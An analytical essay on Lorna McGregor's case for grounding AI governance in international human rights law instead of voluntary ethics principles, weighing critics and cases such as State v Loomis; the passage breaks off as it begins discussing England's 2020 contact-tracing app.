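# Lorna McGregor's argument for human rights law over voluntary AI ethics principles

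## McGregor's position and the terms of the dispute

Lorna McGregor is a professor of international human rights law at the University of Essex. She argues that the governance of artificial intelligence should start from international human rights law, meaning the treaties, custom and case law that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil individual rights. The argument took shape around 2018, when technology companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing statements of values for AI, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. These AI ethics principles are voluntary, and no court enforces them. McGregor, who has made most of her case with co-authors, holds that states already have human rights duties that cover the design and use of algorithms.

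McGregor came to the subject from other parts of human rights law. Before becoming an academic, she worked at REDRESS, which helps torture survivors, and at the International Bar Association. Many of her earlier articles concern torture, state immunity and remedies for victims, which may be why she gives remedies so much space in her writing on algorithms. Since 2015, according to her University of Essex staff page, *Professor Lorna McGregor*, she has directed the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project, a research programme with roughly £5 million in public funding and more than 30 academics in law, computer science, philosophy and other fields. She was also a commissioner of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body responsible for equality law in Britain, from 2015 to 2019, according to *Lorna McGregor*, her author page on the International Committee of the Red Cross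 (ICRC) blog.

### Legal duties and voluntary principles

A human right legally binds a state if the state has ratified a treaty that contains it, or if the right belongs to customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as obligatory. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, is not a treaty. Two later treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, turned most of its contents into obligations for the states that joined them. Regional treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights added courts that hear complaints from individuals.

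Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties into duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. If a state benefits office uses software to score claimants for fraud risk, the duty to respect forbids it to violate their rights in doing so, for instance by discriminating against some of them. The duty to protect is a duty of due diligence, which requires the state to take reasonable steps against harm by third parties, such as a private lender that uses similar software. The duty to fulfil requires positive measures, such as making sure people without an internet connection can still claim benefits. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to respect rights, but the principles are not legally binding.

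Google's AI principles, which its chief executive Sundar Pichai published in June 2018, are a voluntary standard. Google wrote them, decides what they mean and can amend them without anyone else's approval. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?*, a commentary on the dispute, points to Google's acknowledgement that the distinction between fair and unfair bias "differs across cultures and societies". The acknowledgement is reasonable, but it leaves open whose culture should decide for a product used worldwide. The commentary also speculates that ethics guidelines came first because Europe, the United States and China were competing over AI, and general guidelines looked less likely than law to slow anyone down.

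### The argument in five premises

McGregor and her co-authors do not number their steps, but the argument comes down to this:

1. Governing AI needs a shared standard of harm.
2. It needs duties assigned to identified actors across the algorithmic life cycle, meaning the stages from conception and design through development to use.
3. It needs oversight of those actors, and remedies for the people they harm.
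4. International human rights law already supplies these things.
5. Voluntary AI ethics principles do not.

So the governance of AI should start from international human rights law.

McGregor makes the argument most fully in a 2019 article with Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng, her colleagues on the Essex project. For premise 1, they point out that writers on algorithms use "bias" and "unfairness" in many senses, often without choosing between them, and that a company free to choose its own definition may choose a narrow one. They give the example of a firm whose community values cover privacy but leave out freedom of expression or discrimination.

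Premise 2 reflects how many organisations can be involved in developing and using an algorithm. A firm may build a risk-scoring tool that a police force then buys and adapts. On the 2019 account, the developer must look for possible harm and specify the conditions in which the tool works, including the data it needs and how accurate it is. The buyer must carry out its own human rights impact assessment, which checks the system against the full range of human rights, and repeat it if the use changes. The buyer is responsible if it misuses a tool that the developer specified properly, but the developer is responsible if the buyer does everything right and the fault lies in the design.

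Fixing a system is only part of remedying a wrong (premise 3). Engineers who find bias in a model tend to correct only the model, but an effective remedy also includes redress for the person harmed and steps to keep the harm from recurring. People often do not know that an algorithm played a part in a decision about them, so McGregor, Murray and Ng would let them bring a claim on suspicion, before they can prove it.

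The argument depends mostly on its last two premises. Premise 4 is a large claim about law that states wrote to address other problems, and it is clearly weaker for companies than for governments. Premise 5 is easiest to defend as a claim about enforcement. A company can write a good definition of harm and a complaints procedure into its principles, but those principles cannot easily bind it if it later changes its mind.

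### From the 2018 report to the 2021 keynotes

*The Universal Declaration of Human Rights at 70* (McGregor, Ng and colleagues 2018), the first long statement of the argument, appeared on 20 December 2018 for the Declaration's seventieth anniversary. McGregor, Ng and Ahmed Shaheed wrote it with Elena Abrusci, Catherine Kent, Murray and Carmel Williams. It covers the effects of AI on education, work, health, later life, policing and refugees before turning to governance. They criticise that year's national strategies and company principles, including Google's and Microsoft's, fairly mildly, saying that some current approaches can imply that regulation is "starting from first principles" when the debate should begin with existing law. They are blunter at the end, where they write that "there is no need to reinvent the wheel." They think the remaining task is to put the existing framework into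 practice and apply it to companies as well as states.

They recommend a human rights-based approach, which takes the standards, procedures and tests of success for policy from human rights law. The approach began in development aid and extends beyond legal obligation to principles such as participation and inclusion. They also want AI policy to rest on a neglected right in Article 27 of the Declaration, the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Taking this right seriously would require a government to ask who gains from a technology as well as whom it hurts. At the launch, McGregor said that states and businesses were writing AI policies while human rights were "not yet sitting at the heart" of the technology or its governance (University of Essex, *Human rights need to be at heart of big data and AI*, 2018).

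The 2019 article narrows the subject to decisions that algorithms make or inform. McGregor, Murray and Ng direct most of their criticism at proposals to make algorithms more transparent and explainable, which they consider necessary but not sufficient. They mention ethics only briefly, describing efforts to build ethical values into software at the design stage as a welcome start that needs to go further.

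A year later, the Scottish Human Rights Commission commissioned a report on the Scottish Government's digital strategy. McGregor and Rau (2020), in *Submission to Scottish Government on Consultation on the Digital Strategy for Scotland*, respond to the worry that no law exists for AI. They write that states without dedicated legislation are not in a "regulatory void", because human rights obligations still govern the state's own use of technology and require it to guard against harm by others. The submission also bears on a gap in the five premises, which do not show that human rights law is a better place to start than a new AI statute, even though a statute would bind companies too. McGregor and Rau make room for both, since they expect national strategies to translate human rights obligations into the digital sphere and to prepare the ground for legislation.

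The Scottish report also summarises a survey of national AI strategies by McGregor and Abrusci. Many of the strategies referred to privacy, and fewer to discrimination or freedom of expression. Only a few discussed health, education or work, and with one exception they did not use the language of rights to do so. Very few mentioned access to justice or remedies. McGregor and Rau conclude that no state had adopted a full human rights-based approach. The survey gives premise 5 some support, because a government's strategy is also a voluntary statement of values. But the omissions do not show that such documents cannot cover these subjects, and Malta's strategy did call for accessible complaints procedures for people harmed by AI systems.

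McGregor gave four keynotes in 2021. Only titles and dates survive:

- 27 May, Asia Human Rights Forum: "Human Rights Impact Assessments in the Age of Digitisation and AI"
- 7 June, Not Equal Summer School: "The Evolution of Social Justice in the Age of Digital Networks and Machine Learning"
- 13 July, an engineering conference on fuzzy systems: a talk whose title begins "Why Human Rights Matter" and goes on to the building and use of new technology
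- 7 September, Asser Institute in The Hague: "Can Digital Tech and AI Advance Human Rights?"

In December 2021 she also joined the panel *The challenges of AI Human Rights Impact Assessments* at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The titles are consistent with the earlier texts and give no evidence that her view changed, but titles alone can't establish more than that.

In her later work, McGregor applies the approach more than she defends it. The University of Essex lists a 2022 report with Neil Crowther on technology in older people's social care, a 2023 report with Petra Molnar on digital borders, and a 2024 chapter on how to research the human rights impact of new technologies. The chapter is the latest listed item on technology, and the only grant listed for 2025 concerns prison overcrowding. Her recorded views on voluntary principles therefore date mostly from 2018 to 2020, before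 the European Union proposed its AI Act and before chatbots came into wide public use. She and her co-authors mainly had in mind systems that score, sort and predict.

The work's influence is harder to judge. The University of Essex's *Viewing the risks of Artificial Intelligence through a human rights lens* describes the project's researchers as "among the first to argue" that existing human rights law is adaptable enough for AI, and reports that the UN Secretary-General cited them in support of that view. This is the university's account of its own success, though the citation can be checked.

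### Law in place of ethics, or law as the framework

McGregor could mean that governments and companies should drop their ethical principles and apply human rights law instead, or that human rights law should be the framework into which ethical reflection, audits and technical tools fit.

I think the texts taken together clearly support the framework reading, although some of her language leans towards replacement. She, Murray and Ng insist that dealing with the harm algorithms do is not voluntary, and the remark about reinventing the wheel suggests that the ethicists were wasting their time.

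In their 2019 article, McGregor and her co-authors present human rights law as an organising framework that can accommodate other approaches, including technical ones. They say explicitly that it is no panacea and do not offer it as an exclusive or ready-made solution. They leave some problems to other fields, such as data protection law. In 2018, McGregor and colleagues wrote that statements of principles such as those companies had adopted "would all benefit from" the systematic inclusion of a human rights-based approach. They did not ask companies to withdraw theirs. McGregor and Rau also want digital strategies to confirm "the key legal and ethical principles" for technology.

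The choice of reading affects which objections count. Some critics argue that human rights law needs ethics to interpret it and fill its gaps. This would be a serious problem if McGregor wanted to replace ethics, but on the framework reading she can accept much of it. That reading still commits her to giving human rights law priority. If a system meets a company's own fairness principle but violates someone's right, the company's approval does not make the system acceptable. Objections to premise 4 also keep their full force, since a framework that lacked the standards, duties or remedies she attributes to human rights law would organise very little.

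### Others who pressed the case for rights

Others shared McGregor's position, and several criticised ethical principles more harshly than she did. The Toronto Declaration, a civil society statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, came out in May 2018, a month before Google's principles. In the Declaration's *Human rights and AI*, its supporters write that ethical principles "are not universal, measurable or enforceable". But they also call rights and ethics complementary, and describe human rights as ethics "codified with law".

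The sharpest attack on voluntary codes comes from Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*. Their subtitle promises an end to "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to protect a reputation or hold off regulation. AI ethics, they write, has become an "empty vessel" into which anyone, the large technology companies included, can pour the content they prefer. They give four reasons for filling it with human rights:

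- Human rights instruments share a commitment to the equal dignity of every person.
- Protecting rights is part of what makes a state a constitutional democracy, whereas most ethics codes rest on no particular vision of political community.
- Human rights law has a settled method for conflicts between values. A state may restrict free expression to protect privacy, for example, but only by law, and only as far as necessary.
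- Courts and monitoring bodies already exist to apply the standards.

Yeung and colleagues cite the 2019 article by McGregor, Murray and Ng among the work that supports their position, but their conclusion differs from the article's. They present human rights as the most promising *ethical* standards for AI, which makes rights the content of AI ethics. They concede that rights will address many but not all of the concerns that the term "AI ethics" covers.

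Kate Jones, in a paper for the London international affairs institute Chatham House, objects to treating human rights as a mere element of ethics. She wants the two to stand in parallel and says that neither can substitute for the other. She argues that human rights are being neglected, since many sets of AI principles never mention them and, of those that do, only around 15 per cent use them as a framework. The spread of such principles, she writes, has caused "more confusion than clarity". She also uses history to support McGregor's point about reinventing the wheel. In the 1940s human rights had wide public support but no agreed content, much like AI ethics now, and it took worldwide consultation, negotiation and political compromise to produce the Universal Declaration and the treaties that followed. Jones sees no evidence that governments would find it any easier to agree on AI ethics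 from scratch.

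## Whether human rights law defines harm better than ethical principles

Worldwide agreement on human rights helps with AI only if the agreed texts are precise enough to determine when an algorithm has harmed someone. McGregor, Murray and Ng think they are, and their main example is the word "bias". In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. In ordinary speech, it means preference or unfairness. Lawyers consider whether a difference in treatment is unlawful, and many statistically biased systems are lawful. A developer who has measured one kind of bias may therefore still not know whether the product breaks the law.

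Human rights lawyers have more settled tests for discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it.

### A credit model with two approval rates

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply. The figures are invented.

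| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Approved and repay | 540 | 360 |
| Approved and default | 60 | 40 |

The bank has promised to be fair. In both groups, 90 per cent of approved borrowers repay and 90 per cent of the people who would repay get a loan, so the model meets two common definitions of fairness. But it approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, and some people define fairness as equal approval rates. No useful model could meet all three definitions here, because the two groups repay at different rates. The bank has to give up one definition, and its promise to be fair doesn't specify which.

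A court hearing a discrimination claim would first ask whether the model used ethnicity as an input. If it did, the claim would be one of direct discrimination. If it used postcode instead, and most of group B lives in a few districts, the gap in approval rates would be evidence that a neutral-looking rule puts group B at a disadvantage. The bank would then have to show that using postcodes is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, such as avoiding bad loans. It would struggle to do so if a less harmful model would work nearly as well.

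Now suppose that, without the postcode, the model would approve 440 people in group B, and that 30 of the extra 40 would repay. Group A's results stay the same. Defaults rise from 100 in 1,000 loans to 110 in 1,040, or from 10 to about 10.6 per cent. The bank must explain why avoiding that rise justifies turning away 30 people who would have repaid, and it may well fail. Even if it does, it might not have to raise group B's approval rate to 60 per cent, because the remaining gap may be justified.

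So the legal test is much more specific than the word "fairness". It requires the lender to account for the gap and look for alternatives. But it does not specify how large a gap must be to count, or how many extra defaults a lender must tolerate, and two courts could reasonably differ. International human rights law also applies to private banks mainly through the equality legislation that states pass, which varies in its details.

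McGregor, Murray and Ng add that looking only for bias is too narrow, even when bias is well defined. Credit scores can affect where people live and whether they get a job. Some newer scores draw on social media activity and shopping habits, and a person's low score may pull down the scores of friends and neighbours. A human rights impact assessment would cover housing and work as well as discrimination. Similarly, even if engineers removed all racial bias from a sentencing tool, questions about liberty and a fair trial could remain.

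### What the voluntary guidelines contain

A company could write all of this into its own principles. To see how often that happens, Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons (2021), in *Emerging Consensus on 'Ethical AI'*, reviewed 15 guidelines they had selected as the strongest on human rights and on global health. They judged the guidelines against three human rights principles (equality, participation and accountability) and looked at how each guideline treated the right to privacy.

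About half of the 15 guidelines were based on international human rights law and included the principles, though even these could have given more detail on putting them into practice. The guidelines based on ethics came disproportionately from corporations and other interest groups. They mentioned human rights but focused only on privacy. They were weak on inequality and discrimination, and their accountability measures often included transparency but not enforcement.

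A random sample would probably have scored lower, so the selection makes this result worse for voluntary principles. But the criteria came from human rights, so guidelines that used other terms were likely to score lower. The review shows what these documents tend to omit, but it can't show that an ethics document has to omit it.

The ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019 do better. As Sartor (2020) summarises them in *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, their account of fairness includes freedom from "unfair bias, discrimination, and stigmatisation" and the ability to contest a decision and seek effective redress. This counts against any claim that voluntary principles cannot describe harm or remedies. But the expert group grounded its guidelines in fundamental rights, which is roughly what McGregor recommends, and the phrase "unfair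 bias" still leaves the bank with its original problem.

### When rights conflict

The credit example involves a single right, while Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, focuses more on conflicts between rights. Cansu Canca, a philosopher who directs the AI Ethics Lab, was responding to the suggestion that the Universal Declaration could replace ethics. She argues that the Declaration has wide agreement because it is so general, and that ethicists agree at that level too. Hardly anyone denies that health, education and self-government matter. Decisions are difficult when people have to give up some of one to get more of another.

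Her example is a diagnostic tool that needs patient data. Better diagnosis serves the rights to life and to an adequate standard of living, among others, but collecting the data intrudes on patients' privacy. If engineers can build the tool without violating anyone's privacy, there is no conflict, and any ethical theory would also recommend that solution. If they can't, she thinks the Declaration provides no way to resolve the conflict. A utilitarian would look for the design that does the least harm overall. A Kantian would ask what respect for patients requires when only someone using sophisticated methods could identify them from the records. Theorists of social justice would look at how the choice affects different parts of society.

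This is a good objection to using the Declaration by itself, although Article 29 does allow legal limits on rights for the sake of other people's rights, morality, public order and the general welfare. McGregor also relies on far more than the Declaration. Under the treaties and their case law, a court would ask whether any law authorises this use of patient data, whether the developers could manage with less of it, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining intrusion. Many cases end before that last step, because a hospital that could have used less data usually has no good reason for using more.

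Canca is right that the last step, judging proportionality, depends on values, because a judge has to decide whether faster diagnosis is worth some loss of privacy. But under her alternative, utilitarians and Kantians may disagree about the patient data, and the hospital then has to choose between them, whereas a court can at least end the dispute. Canca accepts that the Declaration is a good tool for spotting problems, so her position is close to McGregor's on the framework reading.

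### When the law itself may be wrong

John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, believes in human rights but doubts that the law states them reliably. He understands them as moral rights that people have simply because they are human. In his 2019 article *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, he argues that international human rights law exists to give effect to these rights where law is a suitable means. He calls it "a kind of idolatry" to treat the law, which fallible people made, as if it were sound morality.

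He says human rights lawyers often mistake interests for rights. Someone who loses a job they wanted to a better candidate in a fair competition has suffered a setback, but nobody has wronged them. An interest grounds a right only if it is enough to justify a duty on others, and that duty must be possible to perform, not excessively burdensome, and compatible with other rights. McGregor, Murray and Ng count a violation of any internationally agreed right as harm. If some of those rights are only interests, their definition of harm is too broad.

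In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, a later work on AI, Tasioulas suggests that the list is also too short. He asks how human rights could be the overarching framework for AI ethics when AI harms the environment in ways that matter apart from their effects on people. He also mentions mercy, kindness and solidarity, which are important even though we do not think we have a right to them.

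Sartor's legal theory supports the point about the environment. On his account, a person has a right when their interest is reason enough to put someone else under a duty. A duty to build environmentally friendly AI protects a collective interest, and a company can breach it without affecting any particular individual. A system that wastes a great deal of electricity might therefore pass a human rights impact assessment. The UN General Assembly has since narrowed this gap by recognising, in 2022, a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, but that right belongs to people, not to animals or rivers.

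Tasioulas also objects to equating ethics with self-regulation. In his lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he blames the technology industry for this equation and says that critics who accept it have adopted the industry's ideology. For him, ethics covers how to live and what we owe to others, so legislators who ban facial recognition are making ethical judgements just as much as a company that writes a code of conduct. McGregor's criticism of voluntary principles (premise 5) can still hold, because those principles are unenforceable, but it is not an argument against ethics in Tasioulas's wider sense.

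Oddly enough, it is Tasioulas who gives the best short defence of using law as the standard. He explains in the 2019 article what law can add to morality:

- It gives people a public statement of each right that they can use without agreeing on the moral reasons behind it.
- Where several interpretations are reasonable, it can single out one, so that people know what to expect from each other.
- It can draw lines that moral reasoning leaves vague, such as which forms of hate speech fall outside free speech, and settle who owes what to whom.
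- It can come with enforcement.

Lenders and applicants need this kind of help with the credit model. Moral argument is unlikely to establish precisely how many extra defaults a bank should tolerate, but both groups need an answer, preferably a shared one.

### How law and ethics might divide the work

Sartor separates three questions that debates about AI tend to confuse: how people ought to use AI, what the law now requires, and what the law should require. For example, a platform may have an ethical duty to counter all hate speech and to use AI filters to do so. He thinks the legal duty should cover only extreme, unambiguous cases that are likely to cause serious harm, because a broad duty with heavy penalties could damage freedom of speech. So legislators should leave plenty of unethical conduct unregulated, and a company code is one of the few ways to deal with it.

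He also points out that "the right to privacy" can refer to a moral right, a right in UN treaties, rights in the European Convention and the EU Charter, or several more specific rights in EU data protection law. These rights protect the same interest but differ in what they require and from whom. This qualifies the claim that human rights law offers an agreed standard of harm, because people widely agree that privacy deserves protection but agree much less on what a particular developer has to do to protect it.

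Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who supports a human rights-based approach to AI, has considered the criticisms that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract to guide how AI is governed. She doesn't think any of them is a reason to abandon the approach, but she wants legislators to turn the rights into more concrete rules where necessary. The bank's difficulties with its postcodes suggest she is right to want such rules.

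### McGregor's reply to Tasioulas

McGregor's *Looking to the Future* replied to Tasioulas in the same 2019 issue of the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law*. Much of the reply is about politics. Tasioulas had suggested that defects in human rights law might partly explain the populist backlash against it. McGregor answers that governments often attack human rights courts for domestic reasons. For example, Britain generally complied with the European Court of Human Rights but resisted its rulings on votes for prisoners, which were controversial at home. She may well be right about the causes of the backlash. But people can oppose a law for bad reasons even when there are good ones, so this argument doesn't answer the moral objection.

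McGregor calls it groundbreaking and transformative to convert "ethical principles or human interests" into legal rights that people can claim. Tasioulas can accept this, given what he says law can add to morality, but he objects that only some interests deserve to become legal rights. McGregor doesn't offer a moral test for choosing among these principles and interests.

She then responds to the criticism that human rights law keeps expanding. She argues that most of what critics call expansion applies existing rights to new groups or settings. The UN revised its rules on the treatment of prisoners to bring them into line with current law, and a treaty on the rights of older people could likewise spell out rights they already have. She treats AI the same way. She thinks it would be "perverse" to refuse to apply human rights law where rights are at risk, and that refusing could leave a gap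 in protection simply because nobody had foreseen AI in 1948. One of her examples is a city that feeds data from home sensors, traffic lights and facial recognition cameras into a central database, alongside health, police and education records. The existing right to privacy covers this, and the rights to housing and education may too, depending on what officials do with the data.

This is a good answer to people who say that lawyers keep inventing rights, but a weaker one to Tasioulas, because a new interpretation of an old right can impose a new duty. He would want to test that duty against morality whether lawyers called the interpretation an expansion of the right or an application of it.

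For most of the harms McGregor and her co-authors discuss, however, the objection makes little practical difference, because freedom from racial discrimination and from arbitrary detention would be on any plausible list of moral rights. It matters more for Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, the source of the right to share in the benefits of science. Tasioulas recalls that states argued over whether the article's provisions on intellectual property belonged in the Declaration. Common law countries saw intellectual property as an incentive to innovate, not as a moral right. Even here, Tasioulas and McGregor partly agree, since in his writing on AI he praises the same article for its right to take part in science and culture.

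McGregor also quotes with approval the view that human rights are "not an all-encompassing ethical code", which leaves room for mercy, kindness and the other values Tasioulas worries about. They still disagree, mainly about how to correct the law when it goes wrong. Tasioulas would measure it against an independent morality of human rights, while McGregor puts more trust in criticism from scholars and practitioners already committed to the system.

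### Whether the existing rights are enough

McGregor allows that AI may expose gaps in human rights law, and she mentions proposals for a right to encryption and a right to a human decision. Against the second proposal, she reports the argument that due process already requires a human decision-maker, because algorithms rely on correlations across groups and cannot make individualised decisions. That argument is qualified by "at least given current technological capabilities", and those capabilities have changed. A language model can now process one person's whole file and produce reasons that refer to it, though those may not be the real grounds for the decision.

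In his 2023 lecture, Tasioulas considers a right to a human decision and looks for its basis in human dignity and the capacity for rational autonomy. A right with that basis would still hold when the technology improved. It is a little surprising that Tasioulas, a critic of rights inflation, is readier to consider a new right than McGregor, who was defending human rights law against the charge that it had expanded too far.

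Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, has proposed an international AI bill of human rights. McGregor's 2019 article does not rule out such a bill. She says it remains open whether to apply existing law case by case or to set standards through a dedicated initiative, even one that only declares what the law already is. A bill that explained how indirect discrimination applies to credit models, and who must look for a less harmful model, would be such an initiative. A free-standing right to a human decision would be harder to reconcile with her position, because she wants new rights to remain exceptional and to fill a demonstrated gap.

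The demand for guidance is some evidence that human rights law is not clear enough. Lane's *Clarifying human rights standards through artificial intelligence initiatives* assesses AI initiatives by how they help clarify human rights standards, and there would be little reason to do this if the standards were already clear enough. Voluntary guidelines could help by working out what a right requires of developers before a court has ruled.

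They could also make matters worse. Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons think voluntary guidelines already change the meaning of "human rights", and McGregor acknowledges that the law's meaning may diverge further as more organisations apply it, with some picking only the parts that suit them. A bank that wrote its own account of indirect discrimination could easily leave out the search for a less harmful model, and might never learn of the omission unless a regulator or a rejected applicant took it to court.

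## Which uses of algorithms her reading of the law would forbid or restrict

A bank can usually cure a discriminatory credit model by changing it. McGregor, Murray and Ng think that some other uses of algorithms are unlawful however well the engineers do their work, and that many more are lawful only with safeguards. Their 2019 article contains four rules:

- An algorithm may not do what human rights law forbids a person to do.
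- An algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision that directly affects someone's rights, such as a prison sentence.
- Where an algorithm informs a decision, the safeguards around it have to work in practice.
- An organisation that can't predict what its system will do is still responsible for the results, and its responsibility may even be greater.

McGregor and her co-authors argue that developers should ask whether a use is permissible before designing a system, and again during testing and deployment. They accept that this may delay some systems but deny that it is hostile to innovation.

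### What a person may not do either

Researchers at Stanford University took facial images from a dating site and inferred each person's sexual orientation from the gender of the partners they were looking for. They concluded that neural networks could detect orientation from the images more accurately than people could. They said they wanted to alert the public to what the technology could do. Critics replied that a tool like this could expose people to abuse and put their lives at risk.

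McGregor, Murray and Ng argue that human rights law treats a person's own identification of their sexual orientation as part of their dignity and freedom, so in general nobody else may determine it for them. If an official may not do this by looking at a photograph, the official may not use software to do it either. Accuracy does not justify the practice, because in a country that prosecutes gay people a more accurate classifier would do more harm.

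The words "in general" matter because asylum officials sometimes have to decide whether a claim to be gay is credible. The Stanford researchers made no decision about anyone on the dating site, so the rule might not stop a university from publishing their study, though it would clearly stop a police force from using their technique.

The rule also covers indirect discrimination, but there the ban lasts only as long as the discriminatory effect. Developers can end it by fixing the system, though people already harmed are still owed a remedy.

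### Reasons about one person

The ban on deciding by algorithm alone rests on an inference:

1. Sentencing, bail and parole decisions affect the right to liberty, and detention is arbitrary unless the reasons for it are specific to the person detained.
2. Risk models predict from correlations across groups of similar people.
3. A correlation across a group is not a reason specific to one of its members.
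4. So a risk model cannot by itself supply the reasons that detention requires.

Suppose that 100 people share a defendant's profile and that 60 of them will reoffend (the figures are invented). The model gives all 100 the same score, so a court cannot tell from the score which 60 will reoffend. If it detained them all on the score alone, it would detain 40 people who would not have reoffended.

The makers of these tools largely agree with step 2. The guide to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores offenders' risk of reoffending, describes risk assessment as "predicting group behavior". Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warns that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. Both statements appear in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin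 v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading case on COMPAS.

The obvious objection is that judges generalise too. The court came close to making it when it recalled its own earlier warning against conclusions about human nature that merely "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment", and observed that officials often settle questions of treatment and supervision by intuition or standard practice. The court used this to argue that judges need more information. But a judge who sees twelve arrests and expects a thirteenth is also relying on what people with long records tend to do, and could not pick out the 60 reoffenders either, so if step 3 is right, a good deal of ordinary sentencing is arbitrary.

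McGregor, Murray and Ng answer part of this by saying that the models leave out individual agency and choice. A judge can take account of a defendant who has started treatment or cut ties with the friends he used to offend with. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool misses. A judge also has to give reasons, which the defendant can contest. Part of a sentence is punishment for a past act, which needs no prediction.

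These replies justify the ban, but for a different reason. The defendant is owed a hearing before someone who can respond to what he says, and it matters less whether that person's knowledge is statistical. A future system that could hear and answer a defendant's arguments would then be harder to rule out than the 2019 article suggests.

### State v Loomis and the human check

Few courts would let software sentence anyone on its own. Usually, a person makes the decision with the help of an algorithm's score. McGregor (2022) points out in *Regulating Digital and AI Technologies* that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects people against fully automated decisions but not against decisions that an algorithm merely supports. Protection in these cases therefore depends heavily on the human in the loop, the person who makes or reviews the decision.

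Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that courts should not use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor relied on the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, and gave him consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

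Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy, that he had a right to an individual sentence rather than one based on group data, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account. An expert witness for the defence testified that the court did not even know whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

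He lost 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The justices reasoned that Loomis could verify the 21 questions and answers about his record and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. They thought that taking sex into account made the tool more accurate. But they limited how courts may use it:

- A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison, or the severity of the sentence.
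- It may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions. These cover the secret method, the reliance on group data, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, and the fact that the tool was not developed for sentencing. They also mention studies asking whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

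This formally respects the ban on deciding by algorithm alone, but McGregor, Murray and Ng find the safeguards weak. Calling the scores "evidence-based" makes them look more objective than a judge's own view, which encourages judges to defer to them. The cautions may lead a judge to give a score less weight, but they don't exclude it. Neither the defendant nor anyone independent can examine how the answers are turned into a score, a step where much could go wrong.

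The criticism of the cautions is persuasive. Suppose a judge reads a score of eight out of ten, along with a warning that the tool may overrate minority defendants. Without knowing by how much, the judge can't tell whether to treat the eight as a seven or a four. The justices also had limited information about the tool. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe, although she thought the court "needed all the help it could get".

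The record gives less support to the claim that the score significantly affected Loomis's liberty. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court found that the score had received "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had never mentioned the tool. A judge defending a sentence is an imperfect source on what influenced it, but there is no better one here. The case is therefore poor evidence that a judge deferred to an algorithm, though it is good evidence that the safeguards were weak.

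McGregor and her co-authors rely mainly on incentives to argue that judges will defer to risk scores. If a judge releases someone with a high score who then commits a serious crime, people will ask why the judge went against the score, but nobody is likely to find out if the judge detains someone who would have been harmless. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure how often these incentives change decisions.

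### The choice to use an algorithm at all

Requiring a human check also presupposes that the algorithm should be used at all. In *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, McGregor (2018) argues that adopting a technology is itself a choice about how to govern, and that a public body should have to justify it in public. People would demand an explanation if a parole board announced that its members would no longer use their own discretion, but they might see the purchase of a scoring tool with much the same effect as an upgrade.

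McGregor distinguishes a person who makes a decision with an algorithm's advice from one who reviews the algorithm's decision. If the reviewer has authority only to catch clear unfairness or discrimination and can't reassess the facts, little discretion remains even though a human is involved. Police officers who follow instructions on a tablet may likewise do less community policing and lose some of the public's trust. An audit of the software wouldn't detect these effects, which may occur even if the predictions are accurate and unbiased.

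Wisconsin fits her description well. Its Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 as a statewide tool for its own officers, and judges then received the scores as attachments to sentencing reports. By contrast, legislators in Kentucky and several other states passed laws on risk assessment at sentencing. But Kentucky's law requires judges to consider the results, so making the decision publicly doesn't necessarily lead to more caution.

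McGregor probably overstates how much scrutiny other changes receive, since public bodies alter their working methods all the time without consulting anyone. She accepts that some technology carries little risk, such as software that takes over paperwork so that health workers can spend more time with patients. But she doesn't provide a test for which changes are big enough to need public justification.

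### A contact-tracing app in a hurry

In spring 2020 NHSX, the digital unit of England's health service, was preparing to launch a Covid-19 contact-tracing app within weeks. Phones would use Bluetooth to log other phones nearby. A user who developed symptoms could choose to tell the health service, which would alert the people the user had recently been near.

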